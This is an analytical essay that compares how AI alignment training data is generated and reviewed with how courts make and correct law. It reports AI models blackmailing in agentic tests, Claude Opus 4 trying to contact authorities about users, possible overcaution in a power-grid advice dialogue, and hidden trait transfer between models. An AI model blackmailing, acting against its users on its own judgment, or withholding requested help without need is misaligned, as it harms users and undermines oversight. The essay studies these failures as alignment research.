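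Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misbehavior. The alignment training might have rewarded it by accident, it might have spread from training on other skills, or the alignment data might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about misbehaving AIs. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, as one would expect if alignment training had shaped the Claude character more than the model's general idea of an AI. Alignment also improved during further reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that this training caused the problem.

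In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools to chat-based training situations and made the accompanying instructions more varied, but left the users' requests alone. The tools were never useful for the task, yet the model improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests. This supports the gap explanation, but the researchers changed the tools and the instructions together, and a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem.

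A court system would probably have noticed a gap like this sooner. The first people injured by cars could sue without waiting for anyone to put cars on a list of topics. Real disputes are valuable partly because they bring in situations nobody planned for, and a pipeline that generates all its own situations has no equivalent. A developer could get some of the same benefit by drawing situations from real use. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), for example, tested how models apply rules on 5,000 real conversations sampled from a public collection of a million. But such records lag behind new uses. Logs from a period when people mostly chatted with models would contain little about models with email accounts.

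### The pull of a vivid case

Having to decide a real dispute may also make judges worse at writing rules, as Schauer argues in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006). A rule covers many future cases, so the judge has to estimate what those cases will be like. People tend to overestimate how typical an example is when it comes easily to mind, as when they buy more insurance because there was a hurricane last week. A judge may do the same with the case in front of her, which she knows in detail and whose two parties are waiting for an answer.

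One of Schauer's examples is *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide what expert testimony a trial court should allow. The expert had examined a tire that was worn bald and had been badly repaired more than once, and he blamed the manufacturer. The Court made a rule well suited to keeping out experts like him. Schauer objects that it had no serious data on how many future experts would be like him.

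He also thinks judges may change good rules too often. A rule that gives the right result 99% of the time is usually a good one, but if only the other 1% of cases are litigated, judges see just the rule's failures. Precedent can then entrench a bad change.

Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply published with Schauer's article, accepts most of this but thinks that traditional legal method partly corrects it, because judges who look for precedents and analogies have to read about other people's disputes. In one Kentucky case, a landowner and the owner of a cave's entrance both claimed the part of the cave beneath the landowner's property. A court could compare this with earlier decisions that gave minerals to the owner of the surface. Sherwin doubts that the comparison is a special form of reasoning, since caves and minerals are alike only if some sensible rule covers both. But a judge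 who looks for analogies still sees a wider range of facts, and one or two contrary examples may be enough to reduce the present case's influence on the judge.

Neither Schauer nor Sherwin has data. Schauer warns that his examples might be unrepresentative, and Sherwin says her observations, like his, are analytical. Their disagreement still shows where a similar distortion could enter a pipeline. The developer writes the specification before the generator produces examples, so each example doesn't create a new rule. The risk of distortion is greater when the developer reacts to a striking failure by writing new training data.

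For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that the model still misbehaves in situations far from its training data, much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 does. These scenarios suited the blackmail test much as the rule in *Kumho Tire* suited the man with the bald tire. The researchers noticed this and moved to more varied data.

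Sherwin's remedy would be to show the generator a range of earlier examples before it writes another. This can help with repetition, and Kutasov and colleagues sometimes have a model write several documents in one session so that they will differ. It helps less when the corpus lacks a kind of situation, because a generator searching a chat-only corpus for analogies would find no case about an email account. Sherwin says that past cases give judges a broader view than "imagined hypotheticals" do, but a synthetic corpus consists entirely of such hypotheticals.

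### Arguments without parties

*The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978) defines adjudication by the affected party's guaranteed opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments to whoever decides. Fuller contrasts courts with the judge at a livestock fair, who also has to be impartial. That judge may let the owners of the cattle make their case, but listening to them isn't an essential part of the job. Elections involve arguments too, but voters have no duty to listen, so a voter who falls asleep during a televised speech isn't at fault the way a judge who sleeps through a lawyer's argument is.

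Fuller thinks this guarantee makes courts answerable to reason in a way that voters are not. If the tenant can only present proofs and arguments, the hearing is a farce unless the decision at least claims to rest on them.

On this definition, a generator is more like the judge of cattle. The stage where a model criticizes a draft comes closest to a hearing. Fuller borrows the logician Gottlob Frege's observation that the word "accuse" presupposes an accuser, an accused, someone who hears the accusation, an act, and a principle that condemns the act. Most of these have counterparts when a model criticizes the kitchen knife draft for spending four sentences on cuts and first aid. The critic is the accuser, the draft is the accused, the model that rewrites the draft receives the accusation, and the warning rule is the principle. But nobody defends the draft. If the user had mentioned a tremor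 in his hands, a defender could have pointed out that the tremor justified the four sentences.

A developer could prompt another model to argue for each draft. That model would have no personal stake in the outcome, but most lawyers don't either, and they still argue hard for clients because it is their job. The lack of a real party limits the evidence more than the argument. The tenant knows when she told her landlord about the stair, and she may have kept the letter. Neither advocate can ask the user who asked about cookie dough whether he was planning to feed it to a toddler, because there are no facts about him beyond what the generator wrote.

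With no opposing party, there is also nobody with a motive to complain. The developer's staff want a good corpus, but none of them suffers if the dough example is wrong. Later users of the trained model might suffer, but they don't know the example exists.

But Fuller didn't think every decision should have opposing parties. He describes a woman who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying who should get which. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and another painting more, so each choice affects all the others. Fuller calls such problems *polycentric* and thinks courts handle them badly. Even an ordinary lawsuit can contain a hidden one. Suppose a court finds a railway negligent because it didn't build an underpass at a crossing where someone was hurt. If the line has many similar crossings, building underpasses at all of them might kill more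 people in construction accidents than the underpasses would save, but no one has a good opportunity to point this out in a suit about one crossing.

Deciding what to include in a corpus is also a polycentric problem. A hundred examples about rare, grave harms might each correctly include a warning, but if the corpus has too few examples without warnings, the trained model may warn people about everything. Two advocates arguing about the dough would have no reason to mention this risk. Fuller recommends managerial direction or contract for problems too polycentric for a court, and a developer who adjusts the overall mix is already using managerial direction. The lack of opponents is therefore a stronger objection to how a pipeline interprets a rule in one example than to how a developer balances thousands of examples.

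### How an appeal finds errors

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) explains appeals as an efficient way to use what litigants know. The losing party often has a good idea whether the court made a mistake. If most appeals come from victims of mistakes, the higher court can correct many errors while hearing only a fraction of all cases.

Suppose, for illustration, that a trial court decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. An appeal costs the loser $10,000, and a reversal is worth $100,000 to her. The appeals court reverses 80% of wrong decisions and, by mistake, 5% of right ones. A loser can then expect to gain $80,000 from appealing a wrong decision but only $5,000 from appealing a right one, so only people who lost because of an error appeal. The appeals court hears 100 appeals instead of 1,000 and corrects 80 decisions.

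Shavell's scheme depends on appeal judges looking at what happened at trial. If they reasoned that only victims of error appeal, they might reverse every decision they reviewed, and then everyone who lost would have a reason to appeal. Edward Schwartz criticized Shavell for assuming that judges infer nothing from the fact that someone has appealed. Shavell defended his model in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996).

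Appeals can also improve decisions that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, points out that judges have a reason to avoid bad decisions if they expect those decisions to be appealed. When this works, the threat of appeal costs almost nothing. If a generator writes each example separately, a reviewer's rejection of one example won't improve the next unless the developer changes the generator's prompt or trains it on the corrections.

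He and colleagues say that courts have "transparent appellate review" to keep interpretation in check, and that alignment pipelines "offer no comparable protections". They mainly have in mind Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a separate copy of a model criticizes each response under a randomly chosen principle. The original model then revises the response, and the cycle repeats a fixed number of times with new principles. They note that the method doesn't explicitly check whether the chosen principle applies to the situation, or systematically allow for several reasonable readings of that principle.

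The method does include some review, though, and later evidence suggests that review can matter a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 draft the responses for their advice dialogues. They then gave each finished conversation to a new instance of Claude, along with the relevant section of the constitution, and asked it to rewrite the response to fit that section better. Models trained on the result had a misalignment rate of about 1%. Without this final rewrite, the rate was 19%, close to the original model's 22%. Leaving out an earlier step, which improved the users' prompts, raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

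So the claim by He and colleagues is too strong if it means that nothing in a pipeline corrects decisions as an appeal court does. But the rewrite is more like editing than an appeal, because no one who knew of a mistake asked for it and the second model went through every response, good or bad. Shavell thinks appeals let courts avoid the expense of reviewing every decision, but a developer can have every response reviewed because a model reads quickly and at little expense. The experiment also doesn't show how many drafts misapplied the constitution. The rewrite may have worked mostly by adding better explanations to drafts whose conclusions were already acceptable.

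### A reviewer who shares the mistake

Different judges hear the tenant's appeal, but in the pipeline the same model may both write the draft and review it. It may then misread the rule in the same way both times.

Suppose the generator takes "serious" to mean "likely" and so leaves the warning out of 500 examples about rare but grave harms. A reviewer with an independent understanding of the rule catches 80% of these errors and misses 100. A reviewer that misreads the rule in the same way catches only 10%, perhaps because the harm in those examples is especially gruesome, and misses 450.

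The second reviewer could make the corpus worse. Suppose another 200 examples about rare, grave harms do contain the warning, by chance. A reviewer that shares the misreading will treat those warnings as mistakes. If it deletes the warning from half of these examples, the corpus will have 100 more wrong examples than before the review.

| Reviewer | Errors left from the original 500 | Correct examples spoiled | Wrong examples in total |
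|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Independent | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Shares the misreading | 450 | 100 | 550 |

(A real independent reviewer would also spoil a few good examples.) Repeating the review doesn't solve the problem. If the second reviewer missed errors at random, each pass would catch a tenth of the remaining errors, and 16 passes would leave fewer than 100. But it misses them because of how it interprets the rule, so it will probably miss most of them again.

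There is some evidence that this happens. Training on the scenarios that resembled the test helped only a little when a model filtered out the harmful responses. Kutasov and colleagues got an even worse result when they filtered instead by the scores of a preference model, which rates responses during reinforcement learning. They believe that the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of appropriate behavior in such situations.

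Yet the successful rewriter was also Claude, though it had some advantages over the preference model, including the relevant section of the constitution and the task of giving advice rather than resisting temptation. The researchers had also chosen Sonnet 4 over the larger Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to this kind of misbehavior. A model can evidently review its own work usefully when the developer gives it the right text. That is less reassuring when the text itself is the problem, as it is with "serious", because the model may read an ambiguous word the same way twice.

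A developer can measure how independent a reviewer is. People who understand the rule could insert a few hundred misreadings of it into the corpus and count how many the reviewer finds. This only tests for mistakes that people thought to insert, but it would distinguish a reviewer that catches 80% of them from one that catches 10%.

### Correction after training

Mistakes that survive every review may still show up in the trained model's behavior. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. Researchers found the agentic problem this way, along with others such as a greater willingness to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. They formed hypotheses about the causes, tested changes to the data, and used the changes that worked to train later models. Kutasov and colleagues credit these changes, among others, with large improvements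 from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards.

This does correct errors, but late. A tenant who wins her appeal gets her money, while much of the benefit of the Claude 4 assessment went to the models that replaced Claude 4. An audit of behavior also can't easily identify the faulty example, and may not even show whether the fault is in the corpus or the training, since errors in the two can partly cancel.

Audits can miss things too, since they test a limited number of situations. Kutasov and colleagues say their audit can't rule out scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action on its own. An audit also becomes less informative if the developer trains on situations like those in the test, because a good score may then mean only that the model has learned those situations. Kutasov and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the blackmail tests separate from the training data.

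A developer who wanted something closer to an appeal could start with reviewers who didn't write the drafts. These might be people, or a model from another company that sees the specification and the response but not the generator's reasoning. Reviewing every example this way could be expensive. To choose which ones to review, the developer could adapt a test that Shavell (2010) proposed for courts, under which an appeal is worth hearing only if the chance of reversal multiplied by its benefit exceeds the cost. If a careful review costs $1 and correcting a bad example is worth $20, a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 5%. A knife example with a 1% chance of being wrong can go straight into the corpus, but a dough example with a 30% chance should get a review.

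For cases a little above the threshold, Shavell recommends discretionary review, where the higher court first decides whether to take the case. For training data, a model that is cheap to run could quickly decide which examples get a full review. In court, the loser's decision to appeal helps show which cases deserve attention. A developer would need another signal, such as disagreement among several models about whether an example follows the rule.

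The developer could also keep a record of what the reviewers changed and why. Part of this record may already exist, because Anthropic's pipeline prompts the reviewing model to list the problems in an explanatory document before rewriting it. If the developer saved and searched those lists, it might find that reviewers kept adding the same warning to examples about raw food. That would suggest a fault in the drafting prompt or in the word "serious", which is more useful to know than that one example was wrong.

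None of this gives anyone outside the company a way to start a review. The closest thing to a losing litigant is probably a user who follows the trained model's advice and gets sick. She has a motive to complain and knows something the developer doesn't. But she can complain only about the answer she received, and tracing it to particular training examples may be impossible when thousands influenced it.

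### Criticism from outside

An outsider who could read the corpus wouldn't need to trace anything. A food safety specialist could search it for examples about raw eggs and tell the developer which answers were wrong before anyone got sick. She would have no personal stake in those examples, but neither does a law professor who writes an article attacking a court's judgment about a stair.

Lawyers read published decisions closely because they may need to rely on them or attack them. Schauer counted 222 briefs filed in the US Supreme Court in the last three months of 2004, and all quoted an earlier decision of that court. Criticism may have mattered even more in the seventeenth century. Sherwin cites the legal philosopher Gerald Postema's observation that a decision then gained authority only when other lawyers had taken it up in their own deliberation and argument.

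He and colleagues list public documentation, elections and judicial review among the safeguards that alignment lacks. They also point out that Constitutional AI leaves nothing like a legislative history, the record of debates and drafts that courts can consult when a statute is unclear. In a shorter account of the same work, *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem and colleagues give an example of why this could matter. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the authorities about users who seemed to be doing something egregiously immoral. One possible source is a principle favoring responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run". Outsiders can suggest this explanation because the principle is public, but to test it they would need to see how the principle was applied in the training examples.

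Anthropic has published a little of this material. The report by Kutasov and colleagues includes several of their prompts and one advice dialogue, which they say they chose at random. In the dialogue, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid says that staff must approve any automatic defense that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, and that attackers are exploiting the delay. He asks what the threshold should be. The assistant discusses the trade-offs at length but declines to recommend a number, partly because it doesn't know the details of his grid and partly because it thinks people in several roles should decide.

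A reader could reasonably object that he had asked for advice, and that a provisional range with its assumptions stated would still have left the decision to him. Another could reply that a model should be especially cautious about setting limits on automated control of a power grid. If the objection is right, Anthropic might want to look for the same reluctance in the rest of the dataset, which outsiders can't do from one dialogue.

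## Many judges and one generating model

If the assistant in the power grid dialogue was too reluctant to name a number, the rest of the dataset probably shows the same reluctance, because one model drafted all of it. Case law on a statute usually has many authors. Ten judges might each hear a case about a rare but grave harm under a rule like "warn the user only when the risk is serious". If six require a warning and four don't, readers of the judgments learn that "serious" has two meanings. A generator that interprets "serious" as "grave when it happens" puts a warning in every example, however many it writes, so readers of the corpus may never learn that the word could be read another way.

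Legal realists suspected that a judge's personality affects her decisions. These effects partly cancel out across many judges, but nothing offsets the quirks of a single generating model. The objection is therefore that a corpus from one model is a poor counterpart to case law, however many examples it contains.

### Who counts as an author

A corpus with one generator still has several contributors, including the people who write the specification and prompts and any models that filter or rewrite the drafts. But a contributor that only corrects grammar doesn't affect what "serious" means in the corpus.

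When a word is disputed, the author of an example is best defined as whoever's reading of the word decides the example's outcome. If the person who writes the drafting prompt defines any risk of grave harm as serious, that person is the author of the warning about cookie dough, and using nine more generators would add no authors. If the prompt only repeats the rule, the generator is the author. If a filter then discards every example that warns about an unlikely harm, the model that runs the filter becomes the author, because its reading determines what the trained model learns.

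Copies of Claude both drafted and rewrote the responses in Kutasov and colleagues' advice dialogues, so by this definition the dialogues probably had one author for any word that the constitution and the prompts left open.

Under the definition, case law also has fewer authors than judges. Judges go to similar law schools, read each other's opinions and often follow the first court that decided a point. A hundred decisions that follow one early judgment may contain only one person's reading of the statute. So courts and generators differ in degree, and statisticians have a standard way to measure the difference.

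### What ten thousand examples are worth

Score each example about a rare but grave harm as 1 if it treats the harm as serious and 0 if it doesn't. The average score then estimates how readers of the rule understand "serious". If there are n judgments, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent judgments has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgments:

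m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | Effective number in 10,000 judgments |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. When r is 0.5, the first three judgments count as 1.5 independent ones, and another 9,997 add only about 0.5 more.

The correlation that matters here is between the examples' readings of the disputed rule. Examples about dough, oysters and lightning can differ in their users, tone, length and advice while all relying on the same reading of "serious". Varying a corpus in those ways may help the trained model generalize, but it doesn't add a second reading of the rule.

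The value of r depends on how consistently a generator applies its reading. Imagine that half the models a developer might choose read "serious" as grave and half read it as likely, and that each follows its reading in 90% of examples. The first kind of model treats a rare, grave harm as serious 90% of the time and the second kind 10%. The variance between models is 0.4² = 0.16, and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Their ratio, 0.64, is r, the correlation between two examples by the same model, so 10,000 examples from one model are worth about 1.6 independent judgments.

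*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a similar measurement, in which models chose the better of two responses and each model voted several times on every pair. On a benchmark of 419 deliberately difficult pairs, the correlation between a model's errors on repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula, no number of repeated votes would be worth more than about 1.1 independent votes from Qwen3 or 1.5 from MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

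Repeated votes on the same pair are probably more alike than examples about different hazards, so the correlation within a corpus may be lower than these figures. But even at a correlation of 0.1, which would be low by comparison, 10,000 examples would be equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

### Five models and fifty-six rules

A generator's consistency would matter little if every other model interpreted specifications the same way. He and colleagues tested whether models do, using 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. They rewrote each rule as a direct requirement on a response. Five open models acted as judges: two generations of Qwen, two of Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama 3.3. For each rule, the judges received real user requests and an AI model's responses from WildChat, a public collection, and answered yes or no on whether each response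 complied. The researchers tested all 56 rules on 1,000 of these exchanges and the five rules the judges disagreed on most on 5,000.

They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the judges answers yes, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. The researchers averaged it over the scenarios for each rule.

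For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of scenarios. One of these requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

These rules are strange to apply to a request for help with a spreadsheet. A judge will answer yes if it accepts silence as compliance and no if it requires an explicit statement. Some of the disagreement probably comes from this difference rather than from rival views about equality. But the ambiguity matters, because a generator that treated an explicit statement as required might write a corpus in which the assistant brings up equal rights while fixing spreadsheets.

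The judges also shared a preference for broad readings. He et al. told each one to apply the rules narrowly, by their text, and then broadly, by their purpose, and picked out the scenarios where these instructions led to opposite answers. With no instruction, all five models gave their broad answer more often than their narrow one. The pattern varied by rule, with broad readings completely dominating for a rule about minimizing existential risks, while most models favored narrow readings of one about avoiding toxicity and racism. Comparing the models' answers won't reveal a preference that all of them share.

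Giving the judges a shared method of interpretation made them more consistent. The researchers tried 12 instructions based on methods courts use to read statutes. For each of the five most divisive rules, the judges disagreed most, or nearly so, when they had no instruction. However, the researchers had chosen those rules because the judges disagreed about them without instructions, which makes the no-instruction condition look worse by comparison. Many instructions helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

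The equality rule divided the five models in over 85% of scenarios. Yet it was one of the most stable rules when the researchers gave a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, 12 different interpretive instructions, with entropy peaking at 0.029. A developer who tried those instructions only on that model would have concluded that the rule was clear, and would have missed the disagreement that appeared when other models judged the same responses.

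It seems to follow that a different generator could produce different case law from the same specification. This is an inference, because He and colleagues collected verdicts on existing responses and didn't generate a corpus or train a model on one. They suggest that changing the base model could change the outcome of alignment training. But two models that disagree about whether a response complies with a rule might still write similar responses, so their corpora could differ less than their verdicts.

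### How much a second model adds

Research on models' mistakes suggests that a panel of generators, the counterpart to a bench of judges, would be much better than one generator but worse than the number of models implies, even though the models disagree this often.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. On three other datasets, the number of independent votes ranged from 2.0 to 2.5.

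When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same individual accuracy. The models' errors were therefore strongly correlated, even though at least one model dissented on 681 of the 1,000 pairs.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. At a correlation of 0.39, adding a second model raises the effective number from 1 to 1.4, a third raises it to 1.7, and no number of models can raise it above 2.6.

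Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. The formula then gives a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the majority human label counted as the correct answer and Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing from pooled labels. The labelers also weren't judges, whose shared training may make them more alike. Still, the figures support the intuition that ten people provide more variety than ten models.

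Other studies support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models were more alike. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that small juries of models did not clearly outperform the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

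These tasks all ask for a choice or a score, but a generator writes open-ended text. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave models 100 open-ended prompts and reported that different models produced strikingly similar answers, sometimes with long identical phrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that answers to the same prompt will look alike even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas passed the earlier study's similarity threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so sharing a prompt explains much of the similarity but apparently not all. The critique also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, but it doesn't settle whether the hivemind is real.

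For a corpus, the evidence about judgments is probably more relevant than the evidence about wording. Two generators could produce completely different descriptions of the cookie dough but the same judgment that a small chance of illness isn't serious.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Having one generator may also matter because its preferences could spread through data unrelated to them, an effect with no obvious counterpart in courts. A judge who loves cats doesn't make people love cats by writing opinions on contract law, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported roughly this effect between language models and called it *subliminal learning*.

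*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any output that contains anything else. A second model, the student, trains on the numbers without the prompt. In some cases, when asked for its favorite animal, the student then names cats far more often than it did before training.

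The effect is strongest when the teacher and student start as copies of the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes a mathematical explanation from Cloud and colleagues. If the teacher and student start with identical parameters, then under certain conditions training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in a direction aligned with the teacher's, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

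Tang and colleagues then varied what small models had in common. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any of the control students, who had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. Among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data, only 19% of students beat every control, and the median rise among them was under one point. A shared base model therefore isn't strictly necessary, but transfer through text is usually much weaker without one. (The advantage largely disappeared in a different training method, where the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token.)

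*Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar pattern with a skill. A teacher model that had become good at counting letters answered ordinary, unrelated instructions. Training on those answers improved letter counting by about 17 percentage points in a student with the same base model, but not at all in a student from another model family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer of animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen model families.

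Researchers disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA, which trains only a small set of parameters added to a model. Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA because they found no transfer when they trained all of a model's parameters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. With about 25,800 lists of numbers, their fully trained student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the most restricted form of LoRA. But full training also passed on the preference when they used far more data. Adding new examples strengthened the effect, while repeating a small dataset did not. A developer with a large corpus therefore can't assume that full training prevents the effect.

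The paragraph that Kutasov and colleagues removed from their prompt before training may have had some influence of this kind. Most of its benefit probably came from the open discussion of ethics in the responses. But if the model that wrote the responses and the model trained on them shared a base model, some of the benefit could have come from features of the responses that no reader would notice. Their experiments don't separate these two sources.

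Most of the experiments on subliminal learning involve trivial preferences, so they don't show that a corpus transmits anything important this way. A model can learn a reading of "serious" without a hidden route, because the examples display it. But the experiments do show a limit to independent review. A reviewer from another company can catch a bad reading of the rule, but can't reliably remove a trait that the text doesn't visibly contain by approving or rejecting text. Using a generator with a different base model is more likely to weaken such a trait.

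### Law with one author

A defender of the analogy might reply that law often has a single author too. A country with one supreme court ends up with one official reading of each disputed statute, and lawyers usually welcome the certainty.

A supreme court usually chooses its reading of a word after other people have disagreed about it. The US Supreme Court often takes a question because lower courts have answered it differently. By the time it rules, lawyers have argued for the alternatives and judges have tried some of them, and justices who still disagree can publish dissents. A generator's reading is fixed before anyone has objected to it, and the corpus contains no dissents.

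A legislature is even less like a single author. As He and colleagues point out, ambiguous wording can help a bill pass because each drafter can support it under the meaning they prefer. The staff who wrote the warning rule may have accepted "serious" for this reason, some wanting more warnings and others fewer. If so, a generator that consistently picks one meaning settles a disagreement the staff left open, perhaps without any of them noticing.

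The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a better argument for having one author. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he asked judges to interpret the law, as far as possible, as if a single author with a coherent view of justice and fairness had written it. He thought it would be wrong to settle a dispute about abortion by allowing it for women born in odd years and forbidding it for women born in even years. Each side would get something, but no principle could justify the result. A corpus would have a similar fault if it included warnings about dough but not about equally dangerous oysters, only because two generators differed. Caputo draws on Dworkin's theory of interpretation in his account of alignment, and the theory gives developers a reason to value consistency.

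However, Dworkin's single author is imaginary. Actual law comes from many people who disagreed, and the judge has to find principles that fit and justify most of what they decided. Past decisions that don't fit her principles count against them. A generator's examples will automatically fit its own reading, so the fit isn't evidence that the reading is right.

A single generator can also be consistent without being principled. It might treat small chances of grave harm as serious when people eat but not when they climb, because the texts it learned from contain more warnings about food than about climbing. Its examples within each subject would agree with each other. On Dworkin's view, someone would still have to justify the difference between subjects. A developer who wants the coherence Dworkin valued has to compare examples across subjects and ask what principle explains them.

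### When uniformity helps

Using one generator doesn't necessarily increase the expected number of mistakes. Suppose each reader of the rule has a 70% chance of understanding "serious" as intended. Ten thousand independent readers writing one example each would get about 3,000 wrong. One perfectly consistent generator would have a 70% chance of getting none wrong and a 30% chance of getting all 10,000 wrong, which also averages 3,000.

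A developer who reads 20 examples by the independent readers has a better than 99.9% chance of seeing both interpretations, but a developer who reads 20 examples by the generator will see only one, whether or not it is right.

Uniformity is useful when either choice would be fine but mixing them would cause trouble. For example, if the rule doesn't specify whether a warning should come at the start or end of a response, a consistent corpus avoids training the model on conflicting examples and makes it more predictable for users. Uniformity also helps once the staff have defined a word in the prompt, because different readings of it by generators would only add mistakes. If a uniform reading turns out to be wrong, changing one prompt may fix every example, whereas someone has to find scattered errors one by one.

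When a word has two reasonable meanings and every example uses the wrong one, the error stays hidden unless someone who knows the intended meaning checks the examples. An employee who helped write the warning rule might spot a misreading in the first dough example, whether one model or fifty wrote the corpus. A reviewer who doesn't know the intended meaning needs to see examples that disagree to realize there is something to ask whoever wrote the rule.

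A panel of models can supply some of that disagreement, but having the panel write the corpus would be a poor use of it. If half the generators warned about rare harms and half didn't, the trained model might warn some users and not others for no good reason. A majority vote isn't much better. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. Some of the outvoted correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but the vote also discarded real knowledge.

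Consulting the panel before generating the corpus would make more sense. The developer could give several models the warning rule and a few hundred varied situations, find the situations on which the models disagree, and ask the people who wrote the rule what they meant. They could then rewrite it. In another experiment by He and colleagues, replacing a requirement to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty with one not to "promote or condone" it reduced entropy from 0.265 to 0.027. That experiment measured agreement within one model under different instructions, so the developer should check the new wording on several models. The revision also changed what the rule demands, since a response that never mentions torture now complies. Once the meaning is settled, one generator could write all the examples.

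Such a panel would still not catch a misreading that all its models share. Kohli's nine models agreed on the same wrong answer for 29 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and all five judges in He and colleagues' experiment leaned towards broad interpretations. To find such mistakes, the developer would need to show people some of the situations, including some where every model gives the same answer, and some of those people should not have written the rule.

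## Binding authority and statistical influence

Suppose the people who check those situations find that every model misread the warning rule. In the rule, "serious" is intended to mean grave, but 900 examples in the corpus treat it as meaning likely. If 900 courts misread a statute in the same way, one supreme court judgment could correct them all, but adding one correct example to the corpus would change almost nothing.

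The fourth objection to the analogy is that a precedent binds later courts because of its source, whereas an example influences a trained model only statistically. Both claims need checking, because judges don't always follow precedent and training does more than count examples.

### Following a decision because of its source

Schauer (2008) says in *Authority and Authorities* that he eats spinach because it is good for him, and that this is a good reason only if spinach really is good for him. A parent who tells a child to do her homework "Because I said so!" offers a different kind of reason. The child is supposed to do it whether or not she accepts the arguments for it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such reasons *content-independent*, because their force comes from who gave the directive, not from its merits.

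A precedent gives judges in lower courts a reason to apply a rule even when they think it is a bad one. Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote the *MacPherson* judgment against Buick, chose the rule he thought was best. Lower-court judges in New York then had to apply it, even if they disagreed, because Cardozo's court had adopted it.

Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, argued that an authoritative directive also supplies an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The lower-court judge might expect the *MacPherson* rule to make cars more expensive. If the precedent were just one more consideration to weigh, a large enough price increase could outweigh it. Because the precedent also gives her an exclusionary reason, she may not decide the case on the basis of car prices, even if she still thinks the rule is bad for buyers.

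Precedent matters most when the later court thinks the earlier one was wrong, because a judge who agrees with a decision would probably reach the same result without it. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer describes precedent as an obligation to follow earlier decisions even when they seem mistaken. He cites a federal appeals judge who in 1997 followed a directly applicable precedent but regretted that it compelled a decision he believed was "inimical to the Constitution".

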